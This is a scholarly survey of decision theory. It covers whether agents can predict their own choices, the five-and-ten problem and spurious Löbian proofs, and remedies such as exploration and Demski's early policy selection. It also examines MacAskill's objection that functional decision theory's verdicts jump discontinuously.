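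Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that such probabilities would make principles of rational choice vacuous. Suppose an agent prefers act *a* to act *b*. She should pay any price up to $10 for a bet that pays $10 if she does *a*, because she can then do *a* and collect. If her betting rate equals her probability, she is certain that she will do *a*. But by the weak thesis, an act that she is certain not to do isn't one of her options. Only the best act would be available, so no principle of choice could rule anything out.

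Rabinowicz replies that the offer of a bet can change how likely the act is, so the bet needn't measure the probability the agent had before the offer. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, also thinks that Levi relies on a flawed model of measuring belief. For Joyce, a belief about what one will decide is self-fulfilling. As an agent comes to see that an act is better, she becomes more confident that she will choose it, and that confidence is itself evidence that she will. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. He also holds that, while she is still deliberating, an agent may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do.

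Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the strong thesis. If it were true, a woman who was 50% confident this morning that she would choose red wine tonight would lose that probability when she started to deliberate and gain a new one when she decided. But on the usual Bayesian view, probabilities should change only in response to evidence. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign a probability to her choice when she can't, since she knows more about her own inclinations than they do.

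Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, and is now weighing new evidence. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), they argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because Joyce counts a half-formed intention as partly a belief and Levi doesn't.

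Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* compares two would-be marathon runners. The first has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The second always keeps hers but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runners themselves should think differently, because sticking to the training is up to the first runner and winning the lottery isn't up to the second. The first runner can still use her record, for example to decide how much support she needs. This position seems the most sensible, since it lets her learn from the prediction without treating it as settling what she will do.

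Levi thinks that the strong thesis disqualifies Newcomb's problem, at least as philosophers usually describe it. Suppose that 99% of predictions of each kind come true, and also that the predictor foresees 99% of choices of each kind. Let a be the agent's probability for taking one box and b its probability that the predictor expects this. Then

a = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b) and b = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a),

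and the only solution is a = b = 0.5. The description of the predictor has forced the agent to be exactly 50% confident that it will take one box. But Rabinowicz points out that EDT needs only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, and these can exist without any probabilities for the acts. Policy selection is in the same position. F gives the predictor's response to each policy and doesn't require a view on which policy the agent is likely to have.

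Levi also concludes from his thesis that making a series of choices differs from making one choice between complete strategies, though decision theorists often treat them as equivalent. An agent making the first choice in a series can predict its later choices, but an agent choosing a whole strategy can't, because those later acts are part of what it is now deciding.

### The five-and-ten problem

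A person can perhaps leave open what she will do until she has decided, but a program that proves theorems about its own code may not be able to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) illustrates this problem with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money.

If the agent already knows that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. The expected payoff conditional on taking the $5 is then 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that uses logic instead of probability doesn't divide by zero, but it can have a worse problem. If it can prove that it won't take the $5, it can also prove that it gets any payoff whatsoever if it takes the $5, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.

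Suppose the agent is a program A that spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if A takes the $5, it gets x, and if A takes the $10, it gets y". A takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and the $10 otherwise. The world is a program that pays out whichever bill A takes. If its search is long enough, A takes the $5, even though the $10 pays more.

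Let P be the statement "if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that A finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the $5.
3. A then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. A's proof system can itself establish this, by going through the same steps.
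6. Löb's theorem states that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So P has a proof, and A finds it and takes the $5.

Every statement in this argument is true, including P. A mistakenly uses P to compare two acts, even though the second half of P is true only because A never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the error, because A makes it only after a long search.

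People don't seem to fall into this trap. A man who knows he will take the $10 may find the idea of taking the $5 so absurd that he concludes he would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because he is taking the $10 anyway. But A's absurd conclusion is about the better act, so it can lead A to choose the worse one.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is for the agent to search for any proofs about what its acts lead to, starting with the shortest. It then soon proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the world gets harder to predict. If we replace the world with a more complicated program that always gives the same result, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

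Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that searches in a safer order, from the best possible outcome to the worst. For each outcome, it checks whether arithmetic proves that some policy leads to it, and it adopts the first policy for which there is a proof. If it found a spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem that taking the $5 leads to $10, it would take the $5 and get $5. That result would also be provable in arithmetic, which would then be inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, and it takes the $10. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that an algorithm of this kind reliably finds the best policy for which an outcome is provable.

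The guarantee is narrow, though. The algorithm needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists, and it can't identify a good policy whose outcome depends on chance. It can also go wrong when it evaluates any program other than itself. Suppose a program could output High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code simply prints Low. Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs Medium. Because anything follows from a false premise, arithmetic also proves that outputting Medium would lead to 3, so the algorithm may recommend Medium.

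Another remedy, the "chicken rule", makes the agent do something else whenever it proves that it will perform a certain act. A consistent agent with this rule can't prove in advance which bill it will take, which blocks the spurious argument. In effect, the rule builds Levi's weak thesis into the agent. But in an online discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant warned that the rule assumes the agent deduces every consequence of what it has proved. An agent that proves "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" but not "I take the $5" might not trigger the rule, and could still complete the spurious proof.

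Merely making the agent uncertain of its act doesn't help much. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, worth 5, and would take the right path, worth 10, only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damaged agent would then do harm worth −100. Conditional on going right, the agent expects −90, so it goes left. But going right is a sign of damage only because the agent always goes left.

An agent that explores at random with small probability, as an epsilon-greedy learner does, gets real evidence about acts it wouldn't otherwise choose. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the occasions when it doesn't explore. Garrabrant points out that some experiments are irreversible, such as shutting oneself off. An agent could instead learn from simulated worlds in which its random draw came out differently,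 but then it has to assume that nothing in its environment responds to what it does in those simulations.

Predictor games create a further difficulty, because an act can have different consequences as a rare exception than as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose interviewer can read source code. Suppose that the job pays $100 a day, a theft brings in another $50, and the interviewer rejects anyone whose chance of stealing on a given day is above 1%. A guard who explores by stealing on 1% of days earns $150 on those days and $100 on the others, so stealing looks $50 better. But the interviewer would reject a guard who adopted stealing as a policy, and that guard would earn nothing.

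One participant proposed keeping only an infinitesimal chance of exploring, so that the agent never has to take the worse act. The agent would look for a proof that its payoff is some linear function of p, its probability of taking the $10, and would ignore any proof about what it will do. Garrabrant replied with a version of the problem that has two copies of the agent, who both get nothing if they choose differently. Each copy can prove that they will choose alike, which makes its payoff 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that the other copy takes the $5, which makes its payoff 5 − 5p. If it takes the $5 whenever it finds such a conflict, both copies take the $5, and this completes the spurious proof. The participant answered that the other copy also has an infinitesimal chance of exploring, so neither proof should go through. Whether or not this answer works, the example shows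 that an agent can't avoid knowing its own act just by ignoring proofs about itself, because its environment may contain the same information.

The most ambitious remedy is a theory of logical counterfactuals, which FDT lacks. Such a theory could be used to work out what would follow if the agent's code returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic would fail in that case, and what would happen to other programs that resemble the agent without being copies of it. For example, an opponent might do the same as the agent 80% of the time, or run the same algorithm in another programming language. They weren't sure these questions have answers.

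### When the agent can out-think the predictor

Knowing too much can also hurt an agent that makes no logical mistake. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can only reason in general terms about how the agent chooses, but the agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn whether the box is full.

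Once the agent has calculated what the predictor predicted, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the prediction was. Even a predictor less powerful than the agent can foresee that the agent will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that had settled on one-boxing before running the calculation would have received $1,000,000.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that such a good predictor will adapt to any number, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. If the human had known that the agent would write 5 regardless, the human would have done best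 to write 5 too.

### Choosing the policy early

Demski (2017) proposes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the agent choose its policy after a little reasoning and use the rest of its reasoning only to carry the policy out. The proposal relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or refuted them. The probabilities improve as the algorithm runs, and they behave like prices in a market where simple programs bet on the statements.

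Let Bₜ be the inductor's beliefs after t steps, and let f(n) be much smaller than n. An agent with time for n steps proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. Using the early beliefs B_f(n), it chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility, conditional on its choosing π.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps and performs π(Bₙ), the act that the policy prescribes for its later beliefs.

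The agent's later beliefs play the role that the observation plays in updateless decision theory 1.1. The agent still uses everything it works out, but only in the way its policy prescribes. *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the proposal, suggests that much of the benefit may come from having policies about a few key beliefs.

The agent also explores by occasionally choosing a policy in a way that its early beliefs can't predict. This solves the five-and-ten problem over a long enough series of cases, because the agent can't keep believing the $10 is worthless if it sometimes takes it.

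In Agent Simulates Predictor, the method works if f(n) is small enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice of policy. The agent's early beliefs don't yet include the prediction, but they reflect the link between the policy and the prediction, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor fills the box only above some level of confidence, such as 95%, the agent one-boxes just often enough to reach that level, as in the simpler threshold games.

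The method also handles a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The payoffs are the same, and an odd digit takes the place of tails. If the agent's early probability that the digit is odd is c, a policy of paying is worth

10,000(1 − c) − 100c = 10,000 − 10,100c.

This stays positive until c reaches about 0.99, so an agent that chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit pays. An agent that first calculates the digit and finds that it is odd has c = 1 and refuses to pay.

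Choosing a policy early even reverses EDT's recommendation to pay on receiving the termite letter. Demski's agent chooses its policy before any letter has arrived, and the probability of termites is the same under either policy, so it chooses not to pay.

### How early is early enough

The method depends on the choice of f. If the agent chooses its policy too late, it has already worked out the prediction or the digit, and it gains nothing from having been predictable. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are nearly arbitrary and it may commit itself to something foolish. A slower-growing f keeps more facts out of the early beliefs, but those beliefs take much longer to become sensible. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent with time for a million billion steps chooses its policy after about 50. Demski calls the proposal a "dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing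 f.

An agent may be unable to avoid knowing some facts when it chooses its policy. In one of Demski's examples, a creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs the agent's program only after checking that the agent will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Planting is the best policy if the agent chooses before it knows whether the creator has run the program. But if the inductor starts with sense data or axioms from which the agent can infer that it exists, no choice of f makes the agent choose early enough.

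Demski also expected the method to fail on one problem whatever the choice of f. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it while exploring, and does nothing if the agent crosses for any other reason. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It will then cross only when exploring, so crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion without the initial supposition, and it stops crossing a bridge it could have crossed safely. A slower f delays the proof, but the early beliefs eventually include it. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment, and Demski, who had only sketched it, agreed that it needed a more thorough check.

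When two agents of this kind predict each other in a prisoner's dilemma, Demski thinks it plausible that each would cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it expected of the other. If each adds 0.01, for instance, the only expectation they can share is that both will certainly cooperate. This isn't an equilibrium, since either agent would do better by cooperating slightly less often. Demski also expects the outcome to change a great deal if the agents choose their policies at different stages.

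Later discussion of when to choose has mostly clarified why the problem is hard. Several years after the proposal, Richard Ngo asked in a comment whether the agent could add stages, so that its beliefs after f(f(n)) steps would determine how it used those after f(n) steps, which would determine how it used the final ones. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts a policy should ignore. An agent could hand control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

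Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much too soon but give more influence to its earliest and least sensible beliefs. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can't know which facts to avoid learning before it chooses its policy unless it has already thought about them or started with the right beliefs by luck. On this view, researchers can at most find a stage that works well for the problems agents actually meet.

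Choosing a policy early also binds the agent to its first judgement of which policy is best. Demski thinks a good policy could partly make up for this by consulting the agent's later beliefs about what other policies would do, but nothing guarantees that the agent's early reasoning will choose such a policy. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so it can't have made every decision in advance.

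## Small changes in a case and large changes in the verdict

An agent that settles on a policy before it has finished thinking will sometimes misjudge its case. It may slightly overestimate the predictor's accuracy, or mistake a questionnaire for a simulation. How harmful these mistakes are depends on how a theory's evaluations change between similar cases.

### A switch between nearly equal acts

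When Newcomb's predictor has accuracy α, EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000α dollars and two-boxing at 1,001,000 − 1,000,000α.

| Accuracy α | One box | Two boxes | Cost of choosing the worse act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.501 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |

The recommended act changes abruptly at 0.5005, but the expected payoff from following the recommendation doesn't. An agent who believes α is 0.501 when it is 0.5 takes one box and gets $1,000 less on average than they would by taking both.

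A similar bound holds whenever an agent maximises expected value. Suppose a slight error in describing a case changes the value of each act by at most δ. The value of the best act also changes by at most δ, and the act that looks best is at most 2δ worse than the act that is best. An error of 0.001 in α changes each act's value by $1,000, so it can't cost the agent more than $2,000.

Claude Berge proved a general result of this kind, the maximum theorem, in 1959. Let u(a, θ) be the value of act a in the case with parameter θ, and let

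V(θ) = max u(a, θ)

be the value of the best available act. Suppose that u is continuous, and that the set of available acts is compact, never empty and varies continuously with θ. Then V is continuous. The set of best acts can still change abruptly, but it is upper hemicontinuous. This means that if the cases θₙ approach θ, and acts aₙ that are best in those cases approach a, then a is best at θ. In Newcomb's problem, the best p is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. At the threshold, every p from 0 to 1 is equally good.

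Demski uses this kind of switch to answer the charge that FDT's verdicts are implausibly discontinuous. An act worth 1 is better than an act worth 0.999, and a tiny change in the case can reverse that ranking, yet nobody counts this against expected utility theory. In the same discussion, a commenter called Vaniver gives an example in which insurance against a $10,000 loss costs $100. A buyer who cares only about average cost should start buying when the probability of loss passes 1%, the point at which both choices cost $100 on average.

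CDT has switches like this too. Suppose that with probability c someone fills the box only after seeing the agent take one box, and that otherwise its contents have nothing to do with the choice. One-boxing is then ahead by

999,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c − 1,000,

so CDT switches from two boxes to one at c = 0.001, where the acts are tied.

### From a gene to a simulation

MacAskill's objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* concerns a jump that the maximum theorem doesn't cover. FDT ignores what Yudkowsky and Soares call "merely statistical" links, such as the one in the smoking lesion problem, but counts a predictor's response as depending on the agent's choice. MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates the two, and that a series of small changes can turn one into the other.

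In one possible series of this kind, 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers find the million in every case, and the agent never knows whether it has the gene.

1. A gene inclines its carriers to take one box. It also gives them a scent that makes a machine fill the box.
2. A clerk tests for the gene and fills the box for carriers, without knowing what the gene does.
3. The clerk knows that carriers tend to take one box, and fills the box for that reason.
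4. A psychologist also considers the agent's upbringing and past choices.
5. The psychologist builds a rough model of how the agent weighs reasons.
6. A computer simulates the agent's whole deliberation.

In the first case, FDT treats the chance of a full box as fixed, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. In the last, FDT agrees with EDT that one-boxing is better by $979,000. Somewhere in between, the difference in value between the two acts must change by $980,000.

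If a process either runs the agent's decision procedure or doesn't, the whole change happens at one point, however finely we divide the series. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests this reading, since in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines, all instances of its function vary together. The comparison with insurance then fails, because Berge's theorem requires u to be continuous and here u jumps. The acts aren't close to a tie past the jump, so by FDT's own reckoning an agent who is slightly wrong about where the jump occurs could lose $979,000.

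The standard problem doesn't include enough detail to place it in the series. In a version by Sobel that Barnett quotes, a psychologist may know of a gene that determines the agent's choice, or may have studied the agent's childhood or responses to Rorschach tests. FDT could recommend different acts depending on which of these is true.

### Whether an observer makes the difference

MacAskill also gives a shorter version of the objection, which moves directly from the gene acting alone to someone who checks for the gene and fills the box accordingly. He presumes FDT would recommend taking only one box in the second case, and finds it arbitrary that sending the same influence through another agent should matter so much.

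FDT's defenders reject the presumption. Vaniver points out that the gene still comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it. Heighn, in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 5*, agrees that the observer is irrelevant unless she can work out the agent's decision procedure from the gene and run it. If she can, the case is Newcomb's problem. The supposed discontinuity is then the difference between depending on the decision and not depending on it, which Heighn doesn't find implausible.

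This reply works for the first three cases. A carrier who takes both boxes is still a carrier, so the clerk still fills the box. But it doesn't show where dependence begins in the last three, and it makes FDT recommend two-boxing more often than its supporters might expect. As MacAskill notes, a predictor could do better than chance by knowing how the agent acted before, or by painting the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. Neither method runs the agent's reasoning, and the intuition for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. Demski accepts that some of these cases may be Newcomb problems for EDT and not for FDT, and doubts that one-boxing is clearly right in them.

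MacAskill also describes a predictor who expects Scots to take one box and the English to take two. This example is less of a problem for FDT because people usually know their own nationality. If the predictor relies on nothing else, an English agent can be sure that the opaque box is empty, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

### Dependence in degrees

FDT needn't treat dependence as all or nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when the predictor's model is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". Let d be the probability of a full box if the agent's procedure returns "one box", minus the probability if it returns "two boxes". One-boxing is then ahead by

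1,000,000d − 1,000.

In terms of the dependence function, d is F(1) − F(0), which is 0 for the gene and 0.98 for the simulation. If d rises continuously along the series, FDT switches at d = 0.001, where the acts have equal expected value, so the jump of $980,000 disappears. An error of 0.01 in d then costs at most $10,000.

One commenter shows that d can vary smoothly if we mix the two ends of the series. If the computer simulates the agent with probability w, and the gene determines the contents of the box otherwise, then d = 0.98w and FDT switches at a w of about 0.00102. But this is a lottery between two clear cases, so it doesn't show what d is in an unclear case like the fifth one above, where the psychologist always uses the same rough model.

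Demski suggests how partial dependence might arise even when the predictor relies on nationality. Suppose a Scottish agent takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children. If the agent's reasoning had led to one box, those other Scots might have taken one box too. Their choices could still either reverse the prediction or have no effect on it. If the predictor follows the majority, raising the share of Scottish one-boxers from 70% to 80% doesn't change the prediction, but raising it from 45% to 55% reverses it. In that case the predictor's rule causes the jump, and a theory that reflects it describes the game correctly.

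### What determines the degree

A graded d removes the jump only if something determines its value in the middle of the series. One way to define that value is to intervene on the agent's policy, as Barnett's policy-based theory does. If the agent is a program, an experimenter could write one version that takes one box and another that takes two, show the predictor one of them at random, and compare how often she fills the box for each version. This gives a definite number for any predictor, and the method doesn't force the number to jump when her technique changes slightly.

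But the experimenter has to decide what belongs to the policy. If the gene is only a cause of the policy, changing the policy doesn't change the gene, and d is 0 in the first case. If the gene is part of the policy, changing the policy changes the gene too, and d is about 0.98. The difference of $980,000 now depends on what counts as part of the policy. This definition also wouldn't work for FDT unchanged, because under FDT identical programs depend on each other even if they have no common origin.

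The alternative is to measure how similar two algorithms are. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two machines compute different things, but if it means "positive", they do the same sums in different notation.

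One commenter answers that FDT needs only a translation between the outputs. A simulation that returns "une boîte" is as useful to a predictor as one that returns "one box". But if any translation is allowed, far too many processes will match. MacAskill suggests that some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure under a suitable translation, and the agent would then have to consider how the economy would differ if it chose otherwise. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this result.

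FDT's defenders can also leave the boundary vague, as we do with "bald" or "heap". Demski says some of the vagueness was deliberate, because the name was meant to cover a family of theories, and adds that the relevant counterfactuals may be subjective, like Bayesian probabilities. An agent could then assign a credence c to the claim that a process counts as running its procedure. In the series above, one-boxing would be ahead by 980,000c − 1,000, which again varies smoothly.

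This is awkward for FDT, because the agent takes one box unless it is more than 99.89% sure that the process doesn't count, and so agrees with EDT in nearly every doubtful case. The smoking lesion problem has similar stakes, with $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for avoiding cancer. If smokers get cancer 99% of the time and non-smokers 1% of the time, an agent with even a 1% credence that the lesion depends on its decision should give up smoking, since the expected gain is $9,800 and the loss is $1,000. FDT can recommend smoking only to an agent that is almost certain which processes count. If MacAskill is right that there is no fact about which ones do, it is unclear what the agent's credence is about.

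The graded version therefore answers the charge of discontinuity only for a theory that specifies d. FDT doesn't yet do this, so two of its followers could assign values of d as different as 0 and 0.98 to the same psychologist without either breaking a rule of the theory.

### The same series under CDT and EDT

| Theory | Lead of one-boxing with the gene alone | Lead with the simulation |
|---|---|---|
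| EDT | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| CDT, agent sure that it is real | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| CDT with generalised thirding | −$1,000 | about $494,000 |
| FDT | −$1,000 | $979,000 |

EDT gives the same answer in every case because the act is equally strong evidence in each. It therefore recommends one box even when only a gene is at work, which many people find as misguided as giving up smoking because of the lesion. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" changes this verdict if the gene works by producing an inclination that the agent can feel. Once the agent has noticed the inclination, the act is no further evidence about the gene. If the agent notices only part of the inclination, a weaker link remains between the act and the box's contents, and EDT switches to two boxes when that link falls to 0.001.

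CDT is equally steady if the agent is sure it is not a simulation. A causal theorist who relies on the possibility of being the simulation has the same difficulty as FDT, because a rough model that is gradually refined must at some point become detailed enough for the agent to wonder whether it is that model.

Ordinary CDT also changes its verdict abruptly, in a different series of cases. Suppose that a machine fills the box by reading the agent's movements with 99% accuracy. If it reads the first twitch of a muscle and fills the box just before the agent chooses, CDT favours two boxes by $1,000. If it reads the hand just after the choice, CDT favours one box by $979,000. A random delay in the machine would smooth the change, but with exact timing a difference of a millisecond can shift CDT's comparison by $980,000. Causal theorists can reply, much as Heighn does, that affecting the box differs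 from not affecting it, however little time separates the two cases.

The theory Kment proposes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* is neither CDT nor EDT, but it also draws a causal line. It judges an option by how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes that option and everything causally unaffected by the decision is as it actually is. Where the line falls is open to dispute. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Huw Price argued in 1992 that anyone who believes the contents of the box depend evidentially on the choice must also believe they depend on it causally. If he is right, CDT would recommend taking one box throughout the series.

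Causal theorists have better tools for finding where their verdict changes. Barnett notes that the main formal versions of CDT agree about a problem once its causal structure is correctly described, and experimenters can often find that structure by varying one thing and watching another. FDT has no comparable method for finding logical dependence. But Demski isn't sure that causal structure will always be easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself sees the other player match its every move. The robot might more easily conclude that it controls both players than discover that they run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other.
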